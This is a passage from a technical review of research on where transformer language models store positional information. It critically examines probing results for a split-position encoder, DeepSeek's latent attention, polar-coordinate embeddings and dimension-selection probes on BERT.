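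| | 3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| | 4 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

The published scores are given to two decimals, so a difference of 0.01 could come from rounding alone. At layer 5, the last layer, the semantic block alone scored 0.18 for both absolute and segment-level position, and 0.58 for within-segment position.

The semantic block contains some information about absolute position, but almost all of it is also in the positional block. At layer 4, the semantic block alone scores 0.26, of which 0.23 is shared with the positional block. The 48 coordinates reserved for position hold a nearly complete record of it, but reserving them did not remove position from the other 720. Segment-level position follows the same pattern, as expected, because it increases with absolute position.

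The pattern is reversed for within-segment position. At layer 3, a probe scores 0.75 on the semantic block, 0.06 on the positional block and 0.76 on both together. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that a probe can retrieve all of this information from the semantic block alone.

The high absolute scores and the low within-segment scores in the positional block are compatible. Suppose a 512-token document has 16 sentences of 32 tokens each, and a network knows which sentence a token belongs to but nothing about its place inside that sentence. It could then predict the sentence's middle position for every token. The variance of the index is (512² − 1)/12, and the variance left within sentences is (32² − 1)/12, so

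R² = 1 − (32² − 1)/(512² − 1) = 0.996

An almost perfect score for absolute position therefore does not require information about order within a sentence. Absolute position is also a poor linear predictor of within-segment position. In the same document, the best straight line from the index has an R² of only 0.004. The positional block's 0.06 is somewhat higher but still very low. If tokens of one sentence cluster together in the positional block, as the plots suggest, the network may even be losing the differences between them.

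Block size can't explain the results for absolute position, because the smaller block does better. For within-segment position the larger block does better, and comparing it with random 48-coordinate subspaces of s would show how widely the information is spread. But the positional block was large enough to hold within-segment position, since a single direction can hold one number.

### The same targets in three ordinary encoders

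Lequeu and colleagues also trained three baselines without separate blocks, each with hidden states of 720 coordinates. One adds learned position vectors to the word embeddings, one uses only a relative bias, and one uses rotary encoding.

| Target | Encoder | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | Added vectors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
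| | Relative bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| | Rotary | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Within-segment position | Added vectors | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| | Relative bias | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| | Rotary | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Layer 0 seems to be the output of the first layer, not the raw embeddings. The relative-bias and rotary encoders put no position into their embeddings, yet their scores already differ at layer 0.

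The encoder with added vectors loses most of its absolute position in the last layer, where its score falls from 0.82 to 0.24. (The paper's text says 0.34, but its table has 0.24.) The score for segment-level position falls from 0.79 to 0.23. Lequeu and colleagues suspected that word prediction was responsible. In an ordinary encoder, the prediction step uses the whole hidden state, so position left in the last layer may interfere with choosing a word.

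They tested this by training another split encoder that predicts words from all 768 coordinates. Its absolute and segment-level scores were similar to the standard version's at layers 0 to 4, but its positional block lost much of its positional information in the last layer, while the standard version's did not. The two versions were meant to differ only in which coordinates the prediction step could use, so this is good evidence that the training objective causes the loss. However, training never reached the standard version's last positional block. Each layer adds its update to the existing vector, so positional information from layer 4 can pass through an untrained last layer largely intact. The experiment therefore shows that training the last positional block for word prediction removes positional information from it, but not that keeping that information would have made the predictions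 worse.

Within-segment position is also fairly easy to decode from every baseline, including the two that have no absolute position vectors. Lequeu and colleagues call this unexpected and explain it by pointing to the split encoder, where probing located the information in the semantic block. The relative-bias encoder is the closest match to a split encoder without its positional block, since it has the same kind of bias and its 720 coordinates match the semantic block in size. It reaches 0.68, compared with 0.76 for the split encoder. A network can therefore learn most of this information without a positional block, but this result doesn't show how the split encoder computes it.

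### Why within-segment position may be in the semantic block

Lequeu and colleagues locate within-segment position but do not trace how the network computes it. The following explanation is an interpretation based on the architecture and the published scores.

A token's index does not determine its place in a sentence. Token 40 may start a sentence in one document and end one in another. To compute within-segment position, the network has to find the sentence boundaries, which punctuation indicates. The semantic block contains punctuation from the start, as it does any other word, and the relative bias can then supply the distance to the nearest boundary.

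A small example shows that two attention heads would be enough. Take a sentence with seven words between two full stops. One head gives each word a score of 0 for itself and 2 − 0.5d for the preceding full stop, where d is the distance, and ignores all other tokens. The weight on the full stop is then

1 / (1 + e^−(2 − 0.5d))

which is 0.82 for the first word, 0.50 for the fourth and 0.18 for the seventh. A second head does the same with the following full stop, so its weights run in the opposite order. The second weight minus the first rises from −0.64 through 0 to 0.64 over the sentence. If the two heads write to different directions of the semantic block, a linear probe can read the difference. The semantic queries and keys find the full stops, and the relative bias supplies the −0.5d. The positional block is not involved.

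Training also favours putting the result in s. A word's place in its sentence helps predict the word, since a full stop is likely at the end and a capitalised word at the beginning. Its place in the document, such as token 200 or token 300, helps much less. The final prediction is read only from the semantic block, so any information that helps it has to reach that block by the last layer.

The layer-by-layer scores partly fit this account. At layer 0, the ordinary encoder with a relative bias has the highest score for within-segment position, 0.50. The split encoder, which also has a relative bias, scores 0.43, the rotary encoder 0.29, and the encoder with added vectors 0.20. The relative bias seems to help most at the start, when a head can use distance immediately. The score of 0.20 is a rough guide to how well a probe can do from the words alone, because the hidden state at that stage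 still includes the word's embedding. Training a probe on the embeddings themselves would test this directly. If 0.20 is about right, most of the split encoder's 0.75 comes from context.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) makes it more plausible that networks measure position from boundary tokens. It examined how another language model predicts the end of a line in text with regular line breaks. The model represents the number of characters so far on the current line, and separate features on newline tokens represent the number of characters between one newline and the next. An attention head compares the two. Its matrices rotate the current count so that a line of i characters matches a width slightly greater than i, which makes the head attend to the newline just before the line is full. This supports the general mechanism but not the details of the example above, because the model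 counts characters in lines rather than tokens in sentences.

However, the encoder with added vectors weakens the case for the relative bias, because it reaches the highest within-segment score of all, 0.80 at layer 2, without one. A head can also get distance from absolute positions, by comparing a token's position vector with that of the nearest full stop. The split encoder can do the same through the positional term in its attention scores. In the two-head example, that term could supply the −0.5d instead of the bias, and the probes would give the same results.

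### Does the positional block help compute it?

The low score of 0.06 means that a linear probe can recover little information about within-segment position from p. The network may still need p to compute that position, even if it stores the result elsewhere.

An experiment on the attention heads shows that the positional block does influence what enters the semantic block. For each head, Lequeu and colleagues removed the semantic term, the positional term or the relative bias from the attention scores before the softmax, and compared the new attention weights A′ with the original weights A. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the weights are unchanged:

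D(A‖A′) = Σⱼ Aⱼ log(Aⱼ / A′ⱼ)

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and removing a term changes both weights to 0.5, the divergence is 0.19 (with natural logarithms). Lequeu and colleagues averaged the divergences over 500 WikiText documents and rescaled the three averages for each head, so the results measure the relative influence of each term.

Only 9 of the 36 heads specialised in matching meanings. The positional term strongly affected the others. No head depended mainly on the relative bias, which seems to support the semantic heads. Lequeu and colleagues illustrate this with a text made up of one passage, a second passage and then the first again. Two heads in the last layer match tokens with similar meanings, and the relative bias keeps each token from attending to itself, so the heads can attend to distant matches.

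Both blocks share the attention weights, so a head that attends by position changes the mixture of semantic values each token receives. Some of this probably affects within-segment position. For example, clusters of tokens from the same sentence would allow a head to attend to one sentence at a time. But the experiment measures changes in attention weights, not in the contents of s or in the word predictions. Rescaling also hides the size of the effects. A head with divergences of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001 gets the same profile as one with 2, 1 and 1, although removing a term barely changes the first head's attention.

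A more direct test would disable the positional block while the trained network runs, then probe the semantic block again. In every layer, the researcher would replace p with its average over all positions, both in the attention scores and in the input to the feed-forward step. This removes all differences in p between tokens but keeps p at a typical value, which setting it to zero would not. The researcher would then train a new probe on s to test whether within-segment position is still decodable. The old probe should be tested too, to help check whether any surviving information has moved to a different direction.

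If the score stays near 0.75, the network did not need the positional block to work out within-segment position. If it drops towards 0.20, the network needed the block, even though it stores the result elsewhere. The block and the relative bias might also be able to substitute for each other. Repeating the test without the bias, and then without both, would show this if removing either one alone did not reduce the score by much but removing both did.

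The network was not trained with an averaged positional block, so the score in this test might fall because attention has broken down in general. If a probe for part of speech on the same altered hidden states also did much worse, the damage would not be specific to position. Testing one layer at a time, or only one of the two routes, would also narrow down the cause. Layers 0 and 1 would be the natural place to start, because the semantic block's within-segment score has already reached 0.73 by layer 1.

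In a transformer that adds position vectors to its word vectors, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined five attention heads that write position back into the hidden state. Ten directions hold 99.8% of the variance of the original position vectors, but only between 0.2% and 18.8% of the variance of each head's positional output lies in those directions. The heads mostly write position into new directions instead of strengthening the old signal. Removing from the heads' outputs a 20-dimensional subspace that contains most of this new signal, while leaving the original position vectors in place, increased the model's loss by 0.0117 nats, which is small but 38 times as large as the increase in the control removals.

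The result shows that a network can depend on a second version of position even when the original is still available. The matching experiment for the split encoder would remove the within-segment direction from s and measure how well the network still predicts hidden words. This would test whether the network uses the within-segment information in s, while disabling p tests where that information comes from.

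### Does the split improve the encoder?

Lequeu and colleagues expected that keeping document structure in the hidden states would also make them better representations of language. They tested this on Flash-Holmes, a benchmark that uses probes on more than 200 datasets to measure 65 linguistic phenomena in five fields. They also added a rotary encoder with 768 coordinates to match the split encoder's total size.

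| Encoder | Morphology | Reasoning | Semantics | Discourse | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added vectors | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Relative bias | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Rotary, 720 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Rotary, 768 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Split, 720 + 48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The split encoder comes first in four fields, mostly by small margins. The paper's abstract reports an improvement on 49 of the 65 phenomena, whereas the main text gives the encoder the best score on 42, including 30 outright wins. These numbers can both be right, because the published scores give 49 when ties count and the wider rotary encoder, which leads on several phenomena, is left out.

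The largest gain is in judging sentence order, where the split encoder scores 0.89, compared with 0.72 for the encoder with added vectors and 0.63 for the wider rotary encoder. It also scores higher at identifying a sentence's top-level phrases (0.47 against 0.42 for the wider rotary encoder) and parts of speech (0.71 against 0.63 for the narrower one). Lequeu and colleagues suggest that the additional gains come from preserved structural information, which is plausible for sentence order. The comparison with the wider rotary encoder rules out hidden-state size as the whole explanation, but it does not show whether the semantic block improved or the probes simply benefit from having an intact positional block among their inputs. Running Flash-Holmes on s alone would distinguish these possibilities.

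In the detailed results, the encoder with added vectors and the one with a relative bias have identical scores, to two decimals, on all 65 phenomena. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to agree that closely, and these two differ on other benchmarks. One column may be a copy of the other, which would make the detailed comparison with one of the two baselines unreliable. The rotary results are not affected.

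The split brought no general advantage on practical tasks. The split encoder averaged 0.78 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while the three narrower baselines scored between 0.75 and 0.79. On MTEB, which tests text vectors on tasks such as search and clustering, it scored 0.46 and the baselines scored between 0.43 and 0.47. Lequeu and colleagues describe these results, and those on a question-answering test, as matching the baselines, which seems fair. The split encoder is more useful for studying position than as a replacement for ordinary encoders.

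### Scale, width and other architectures

The networks are small by current standards. Each has six layers with six heads, trained on about 22 billion tokens, and reads at most 512 tokens. A larger network would have more layers in which to move positional information from one block to the other, and longer texts would make absolute position harder to store. Lequeu and colleagues have not tested whether the division holds in larger networks or on longer texts, and all the evidence about this encoder comes from their networks.

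The split encoder also has about 6% more parameters per token than the 720-coordinate baselines. This matters when comparing encoders, for example when the split encoder gets a higher within-segment score than the relative-bias baseline, but much less in the block tests, which compare two parts of the same network.

It is unclear whether the results carry over to models that generate text. Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders because a causal mask would give the network another source of position. Ruscio and colleagues found that absolute position affects attention even in causal models whose positional encoding is supposed to be purely relative. In a split causal model, the mask would affect the shared attention weights and could bring position into the semantic block even if the positional block were switched off. The ablation described above would then have to account for the mask too.

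Lequeu and colleagues mention that such models could store the semantic vectors of a passage once and reuse them wherever the passage appears. The probes suggest that absolute position would cause trouble. It changes when the passage moves, and the semantic block still scored between 0.18 and 0.44 for it, so stored vectors would carry some of the old position into the new text. Within-segment position is harmless, because a word keeps its place in its sentence when the whole passage moves.

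*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) describes a causal design with a stricter separation, in which each token has two vectors. The first contains the token's embedding and never changes. Attention and feed-forward steps read both vectors but write only to the second, and the network adds the two just before predicting the next word. Kerce and Fox trained small models of this kind on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and tested them by weakening attention heads instead of probing the vectors.

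They first identified the heads whose attention to a pronoun's referent changed most when the referent moved. They then suppressed these heads and measured whether the model still preferred the sensible referent, such as a key over a box in a story where someone "used it". The preference dropped by 0.158 standard deviations in their design and by 0.672 in an ordinary transformer. This suggests that position-sensitive heads were less entangled with meaning in their design, though its prediction loss was higher (1.91 against 1.81). But the measure is based on attention weights, so it does not show which vector contains position.

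Within-segment position, a token's place in its sentence, depends on the words around the token. The positional vector never changes, so it cannot reflect those words. If the network computes within-segment position at all, it must store that position in the second vector, together with the meaning.

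## Compressed attention designed to separate content from position

Some language models separate position from content inside the attention step but leave the hidden state undivided. The best-known method is *multi-head latent attention*, which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 model DeepSeek-V2. The model rebuilds keys and values from a small compressed vector, while a separate key carries position. A July 2026 study of a small model of this kind concluded that the compressed vector discards position, but a linear probe on that vector still reached about half the above-chance accuracy it reached on the full hidden state.

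### Why position has its own key

A causal model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens every time it writes a new one. It keeps them in memory to avoid computing them again, and for long texts this takes a lot of memory. Latent attention saves space by storing a short vector c instead. With h(t) for the hidden state of token t, the equations in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) amount to

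c(t) = W_c h(t)

k_c(t) = W_k c(t), v(t) = W_v c(t)

k_r(t) = R(t) W_r h(t)

The matrix W_c compresses the hidden state, and W_k and W_v rebuild a content key and a value for each head. R(t) is the rotation from rotary encoding, with angles proportional to t. All heads share the rotary key k_r. Queries also have a content part and a rotary part, so token i gives an earlier token j the score

score(i, j) = [q_c(i)·k_c(j) + q_r(i)·k_r(j)] / √(d_c + d_r)

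where d_c and d_r are the lengths of the two parts in each head. The model stores only c and k_r. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, give the sizes for DeepSeek-V2. Its compressed vector is four times as long as one head's key and its rotary key half as long, so each layer stores 4.5 key lengths per token. Standard attention stores two for every head.

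DeepSeek separated the two keys for speed. Without a rotation, the content term can be rearranged:

q_c(i)·W_k c(j) = (W_kᵀ q_c(i))·c(j)

The model can therefore build W_kᵀ into the query projection and compare the resulting query directly with the stored c, without rebuilding any keys. If it rotated the rebuilt keys, a rotation that depends on j − i would come between the query projection and W_k, so no single fixed matrix could replace both. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for the separate rotary key.

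DeepSeek reported that latent attention outperforms standard attention. Wang and Kantarcioglu find this surprising because the compressed matrices can hold less information. They suspect that the separate rotary key is responsible for the better performance, but know of no ablation that tests this.

### How position can enter the compressed vector

*Towards Economical Inference* (2025), which adapts existing models to latent attention, calls the unrotated part the "position-agnostic component". The name fits the design, but this part can still carry positional information, because c is computed from the hidden state, which can depend on position in every layer after the first.

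*Short Data, Long Context* (2026) traced this dependence in a rotary model by comparing 64 repetitions of the same input at different positions. The word embeddings and the unrotated queries were identical across repetitions. Rotation introduced differences, which grew through the layers and affected the model's output.

Suppose position shifts the hidden state by g(t) along some direction u. The compressed vector c then shifts by g(t) W_c u, which is zero at every position only if W_c u = 0. A matrix that compresses 512 coordinates to 128 maps a subspace of at least 384 dimensions to zero, so W_c can remove position if training places u in that subspace, but the architecture does not guarantee this. Training might even favour keeping position in c, because attention passes on values built from c, and a later layer may need the token's position.

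### Probing a small model

In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a latent-attention model with 114 million parameters, 24 layers and eight heads. Its hidden states have 512 coordinates and its compressed vectors have 128. In each head, 48 coordinates of the key carry content and 16 carry the rotary part. They trained the model on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on TinyStories and ran all their tests on the fine-tuned version.

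For the probes, they used 100 passages of 128 tokens, or 12,800 token positions, with 80% for training and 20% for validation. They trained linear probes on the compressed vector and on the hidden state at eight layers. For position, the probe had to choose one of 16 bins, which would be eight tokens wide if the bins are equal. These are the validation accuracies at layer 12, with what S and colleagues call *retention*, the first accuracy divided by the second:

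| Property | Classes | Compressed vector | Hidden state | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token names a character | 2 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Part of speech | 7 | 89.1% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| Token identity | 32,768 | 73.4% | 96.5% | 76.0% |
| Position | 16 | 21.7% | 37.2% | 58.3% |
| Next token | 32,768 | 19.7% | 40.1% | 49.2% |

S and colleagues conclude that the compressed vector represents only content and that the model relies entirely on the rotary key for position. They describe 21.7% as barely above the chance level of 6.25%.

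### Does the compressed vector discard position?

An accuracy of 21.7% is about three and a half times chance. For 2,560 independent validation tokens, the standard error would be

√(0.217 × 0.783 / 2,560) = 0.008

or 0.8 percentage points, which puts the score 19 standard errors above chance. Tokens from one passage are not independent, since they share a context, so the true error is larger. If the eight tokens in each bin of a passage counted as a single observation, there would be 320 observations and the standard error would be 2.3 points. The score would still be more than six standard errors above chance.

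Retention is a poor measure here because it gives credit for guessing. A vector with no information about position would still get 6.25/37.2, or 17%. Subtracting chance from both accuracies gives

(21.7 − 6.25) / (37.2 − 6.25) = 0.50

so the compressed vector keeps about half of what the hidden state yields.

S and colleagues distrust the retention ratio for position for another reason. The hidden state's own score is far from perfect, so they recommend giving more weight to absolute accuracy. This is reasonable if the question is how much position a later step could read from c, because the ratio alone doesn't show how weak the signal is. But whether compression *discards* position depends on how c compares with the hidden state it came from, and compression didn't cause any weakness already present there. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deconstructing Positional Information* that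 rotary transformers tend not to form the positional representations seen in models that add position vectors or use no position encoding. If so, much of c's low score comes from the hidden state.

The same reasoning applies to the next-token row. The hidden state also scores only 40.1% there, and retention is lower than for position, but these results do not show that the compressed vector discards everything relevant to the next word.

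Some of the 21.7% accuracy may come from the words themselves. S and colleagues report position accuracies of 13% to 22% for the compressed vector across the eight layers, including layer 0. Position enters this model only inside attention, through the rotation and the causal mask. Layer 0 computes c before any attention, so c should depend only on the token's embedding there. A probe at that layer therefore scored at least 13% without any positional signal from the network. Stock openings such as "Once upon a time" could explain this if the passages begin where the stories do. With 13% as the baseline instead of 6.25%, the share kept at layer 12 falls from 50% to 36%. This figure is rough because subtracting accuracies does not exactly separate the two sources, but it suggests that the compressed vector keeps less of the position information that comes from context.

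S and colleagues do not say whether they kept whole passages together when they split the data, which could also affect their results. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* found that nearby tokens have more similar vectors than distant ones. If the same is true here and the split was by token, a probe could have classified a validation token by its similarity to neighbouring tokens in the training set. This might have helped the hidden-state probe more, since it has four times as many weights per class. If the split was by passage, the extra weights could have made that probe overfit and score too low.

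Accuracy over bins is also a poor measure of how precisely the probe can place a token, because it counts a prediction in the next bin as just as wrong as one at the other end of the text. If a probe's predictions were spread evenly over the correct bin and the two nearest bins on each side, its accuracy would be only 20%, but its R² for the bin number would be about 0.91, ignoring the ends of the text. A probe that identified the first two bins perfectly and guessed at random among the other 14 would have almost the same accuracy, 19%, but could barely locate tokens in most of the text.

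The second pattern seems more likely in a causal model. Ruscio and colleagues found that the effect of absolute position on attention is overwhelmingly concentrated at the start of the text and is small after the first 25 tokens, or about three of these bins. Publishing the accuracy for each bin, or an R² for the token's index, would show which pattern applies.

The evidence that c preserves content is also uneven. The entity probe predicts whether a token names a character, but S and colleagues do not report how many tokens do. If 5% did, a probe that always predicted "no" would score 95%, so the identical scores of 95.5% may be very weak evidence that c preserves content. The probes for part of speech and token identity give better evidence, and both are less accurate after compression. At layer 20, retention for token identity is only 35.2%. The results fit better with c losing several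 kinds of detail, including position, than with c keeping content and dropping position.

### What the study did not test

Showing that the model separates position from content requires probing both parts, but S and colleagues did not probe the rotary key. A high score there would need careful interpretation, because the rotation R(t) turns the key by a different angle at each position. Even if W_r h(t) were the same for every token, a linear probe could read position from the slowly turning coordinates. This would also be true of an untrained model. A more informative test would probe W_r h(t) before rotation and measure how much c adds to a probe that already has the rotary key.

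A random compression of the hidden state to 128 coordinates would be another useful control. If it kept as much positional information as c does, the loss of that information would come from having fewer coordinates rather than from the model learning to remove position specifically.

S and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. They trained one model from one random seed, used only linear probes and had no standard-attention model of the same size and training for comparison. A matched model would show whether ordinary keys and values contain more position than c does. In their only experiment that disturbed the model, they added noise to the embeddings of early tokens and measured how much c changed. They did not remove position from c, so the experiment cannot show whether the model uses the positional information that remains in it.

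*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) provides a better design for the probe. It tested 30-layer models, with rotary encoding in all or some layers, on lists of 20 objects in lettered boxes. The probe predicted each entry's place in the list from the hidden state at the box's letter. The objects appeared in random order, so an object's identity did not reveal its place. Each probe was trained on 1,000 prompts and scored on 1,000 others, and the study repeated this eight times with new prompts to measure variation. Applying the same procedure to compressed vectors would remove the uncertainty about the split and much of the help the probe gets from words.

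Nobody appears to have published a comparable probe of a larger latent-attention model. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as S and colleagues' model, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Larger models might separate position from content either more cleanly or less cleanly.

### Polar-coordinate embeddings

Another design separates content from position within each term of the attention score. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, start from a problem in rotary encoding. Each pair of coordinates in a query or key has a length μ and an angle φ. For a query at position t and a key at position s, a pair that turns by θ per token contributes

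μ_q μ_k cos((s − t)θ + φ_k − φ_q)

The lengths and the angles both depend on the words, so a word can change the distance at which the head's match is strongest. If θ is 10 degrees and the key's angle is 30 degrees ahead of the query's, the match is strongest three tokens back. For another word whose key is 60 degrees ahead, it is strongest six tokens back.

Their method, PoPE, removes the angles that depend on words. Each coordinate c of a query or key becomes a positive length through the function σ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), and position alone sets the rotation:

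score(t, s) = Σ_c σ(q_c) σ(k_c) cos((s − t)θ_c + δ_c)

The learned offset δ_c is the same for all words, so a word can strengthen or weaken a match but can't change the distance at which the match peaks.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested this on a task that requires finding a letter in a string and naming the letter a given number of places to its left or right. PoPE reached 94.8% accuracy, averaged over three seeds, compared with 11.2% for rotary encoding. Rotating only half of the coordinates raised the rotary score to 28.5%. That variant resembles latent attention, which also leaves part of each key unrotated, so an unrotated part may not be enough to separate content from position. However, the researchers did not test latent attention itself.

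The gains on ordinary text were much smaller. In models with 774 million parameters, PoPE lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.85 to 15.45.

Gu and colleagues judged rotary encoding more favourably. It was the best of six methods at classifying the distance between two marked words, which they attribute to the way it multiplies content by position. The two results are compatible because they did not test PoPE, which also multiplies content by position and removes only the word-dependent shift in distance.

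PoPE separates content from position in the formula for the score, but the lengths σ(q_c) and σ(k_c) still come from hidden states, which can contain position for the same reasons as in latent attention. Probing those lengths for position would be the equivalent of probing c. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues measured their models' performance and how strongly the models use each rotation rate, but did not run this test.

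## Finding a property's dimensions with a trained probe

Most language models have no block of dimensions reserved for position, so researchers have to search for where it is stored. They usually train a probe on whole hidden states, then look for a small set of dimensions from which it still predicts well. The main versions of this search were developed between 2019 and 2022, mostly on BERT. In BERT-large, three of the 1,024 dimensions were enough to put the words of a sentence in almost the right order. Later work has confirmed several of these findings but has also shown that the dimensions a probe selects can depend as much on the probe as on the network.

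### Choosing coordinates one at a time

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, looked for the coordinates of a word's vector that carry grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. (Papers on this subject often call a coordinate a *neuron*.) An exact search would test every subset of coordinates, but BERT's 768 coordinates have about 10⁷⁹ subsets of size 50. A greedy search tests far fewer. It takes the best single coordinate, then repeatedly adds whichever coordinate improves the prediction most. Even so, finding 50 coordinates for one property means training 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes.

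Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this with a probe that they fit only once. For each value v of a property, such as past tense, they fit a normal distribution to the vectors of all words with that value. It has a mean μ_v and a covariance matrix Σ_v. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value for a new vector h:

p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_u p(u) N(h; μ_u, Σ_u)

Any subset of the coordinates of a normally distributed vector is also normally distributed, and its mean and covariances are already among the entries of μ_v and Σ_v. Testing coordinates 7 and 212 therefore only requires crossing out all the other entries. Suppose the two tenses are equally common, and coordinate 7 has variance 1 in both, with a mean of 0 for the present and 2 for the past. If a word has the value 1.5 there, the probe gives the past tense a probability of

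e^(−0.125) / (e^(−0.125) + e^(−1.125)) = 0.73

Position is a number rather than a category, but a similar shortcut exists for linear probes without a penalty. If c holds the covariance of each coordinate with position y, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates, the score for a subset C is

R²(C) = c_Cᵀ Σ_C⁻¹ c_C / Var(y)

In the earlier example with p = y + n and s = n, this formula gives 0.1 for p, 0 for s and 1 for the two together. The example also shows how a greedy search can fail. If many other coordinates score 0.2 on their own, the search will pick those first and may stop before it reaches the pair that predicts y perfectly.

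The study covered 36 languages and compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. It scored each probe by the share of uncertainty about a property that the probe removed. Accuracy would have been misleading. In Latin, for example, the probe was right slightly over 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have done about as well.

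With two coordinates, fastText scored 0.306 on average, about twice BERT's score. With 50, the gap was only 0.053. Capturing a property took about 10 coordinates in fastText and about 35 in BERT. The Indic languages were the only ones in which BERT's information was more concentrated than fastText's at two coordinates.

BERT thus seems to spread grammatical information across more of its coordinates, though rotating its vectors could change the count without changing the information. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) found the last layer the hardest to interpret because its neurons are highly correlated, so the figure of 35 may not apply to earlier layers.

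### One linear probe for every subset

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledged that many coordinates are not normally distributed. Their estimates of information even fell as they added coordinates, although an extra coordinate can't reduce the information present. The number of parameters is also a difficulty, because a covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 separate entries for each value of a property, and some values in the study had as few as 100 distinct words. A statistical prior kept the estimates from breaking down completely.

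In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) kept the single reusable probe but dropped the normal distribution. They trained a linear probe on random subsets of the coordinates. Each training step draws five subsets, sets all coordinates outside them to zero and adjusts the weights to predict the property from the remaining coordinates. The resulting weights can be used with any subset.

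Formally, the subset C is a hidden variable that the probe averages over:

p(v | h) = Σ_C p(C) p(v | C, h)

This sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms. Stańczak and colleagues therefore learn a distribution q over subsets and maximise a lower bound on the logarithm of the sum:

E_q[log p(v, C | h)] + H(q)

The first term favours subsets that predict the property well, while the entropy H(q) favours spreading probability over many subsets. In the simpler *Poisson* version, each coordinate is included independently, with its own probability. The *conditional Poisson* version first draws the size of the subset, with all sizes equally likely, and then draws a subset of that size. The probe is therefore trained on small subsets, which independent draws from 768 coordinates would rarely produce unless most of the probabilities were low.

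To compare the probes separately from any search, Stańczak and colleagues scored them on random subsets of multilingual BERT's coordinates. These are the average shares of uncertainty removed, over 29 combinations of language and property:

| Probe | 10 coordinates | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Linear, trained on all coordinates | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
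| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |

A negative score means the probe's probabilities are worse predictions than the overall frequency of each value. The Gaussian probe's huge negative scores come from confident mistakes. Its accuracy, which ignores confidence, tended to be higher than the new probes'. It also did about as well as the conditional Poisson probe on small sets chosen by greedy search. So it can still help pick a few coordinates, but it is useless for measuring how much information a large set holds.

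However, sharing one set of weights across subsets can lower a probe's scores. For six of the combinations, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a new probe for each subset. With 50 random coordinates, the new probes scored 0.36 on average and the shared conditional Poisson probe scored 0.21. A low score from a shared probe may therefore mean only that its weights don't suit that subset.

The search also showed that multilingual BERT reuses coordinates across languages. The 30 most informative coordinates for grammatical number overlapped significantly among Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic. Two random sets of 30 would share about one coordinate.

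### A rotation shared by several tasks

These methods select from the network's own coordinates, but position may vary along a direction that combines many of them. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) instead learns the axes as part of training the probe.

Subspace probing builds on the *structural probe*, which Hewitt and Manning published in 2019 to find sentence structure in hidden states. A *dependency tree* represents that structure by linking each word to the word it depends on. In "The river rose fast", "the" depends on "river", and both "river" and "fast" depend on "rose". The distance between two words is the number of links between them, and a word's depth is its distance from the root of the tree, here "rose". The structural probe learns a matrix B for which ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² approximates the distance between words i and j, where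 h_i is the hidden state of word i. A companion probe estimates the depth of word i as ‖Bh_i‖².

Every matrix can be factored as B = U D Vᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect vectors and D stretches them along the axes. U comes last and doesn't affect lengths, so the probe can do without it. That leaves a procedure in three steps:

1. Rotate the hidden state to new axes: z = Vᵀh.
2. Multiply each new coordinate z_k by a weight d_k, which depends on the task.
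3. Add up the squares.

The predicted distance is then

Σ_k d_k² (z_k(i) − z_k(j))²

and the predicted depth is Σ_k d_k² z_k(i)². Training minimises the absolute error plus a penalty that keeps V very close to a rotation. An optional sparsity penalty, λ Σ_k |d_k|, pushes weights towards zero. A task doesn't use a dimension whose weight is zero.

Several tasks can share the same rotation V while each learns its own scaling vector d. Sharing V lets researchers count the dimensions that two tasks have in common. If each task had its own rotation, dimension 5 for syntax would be unrelated to dimension 5 for position.

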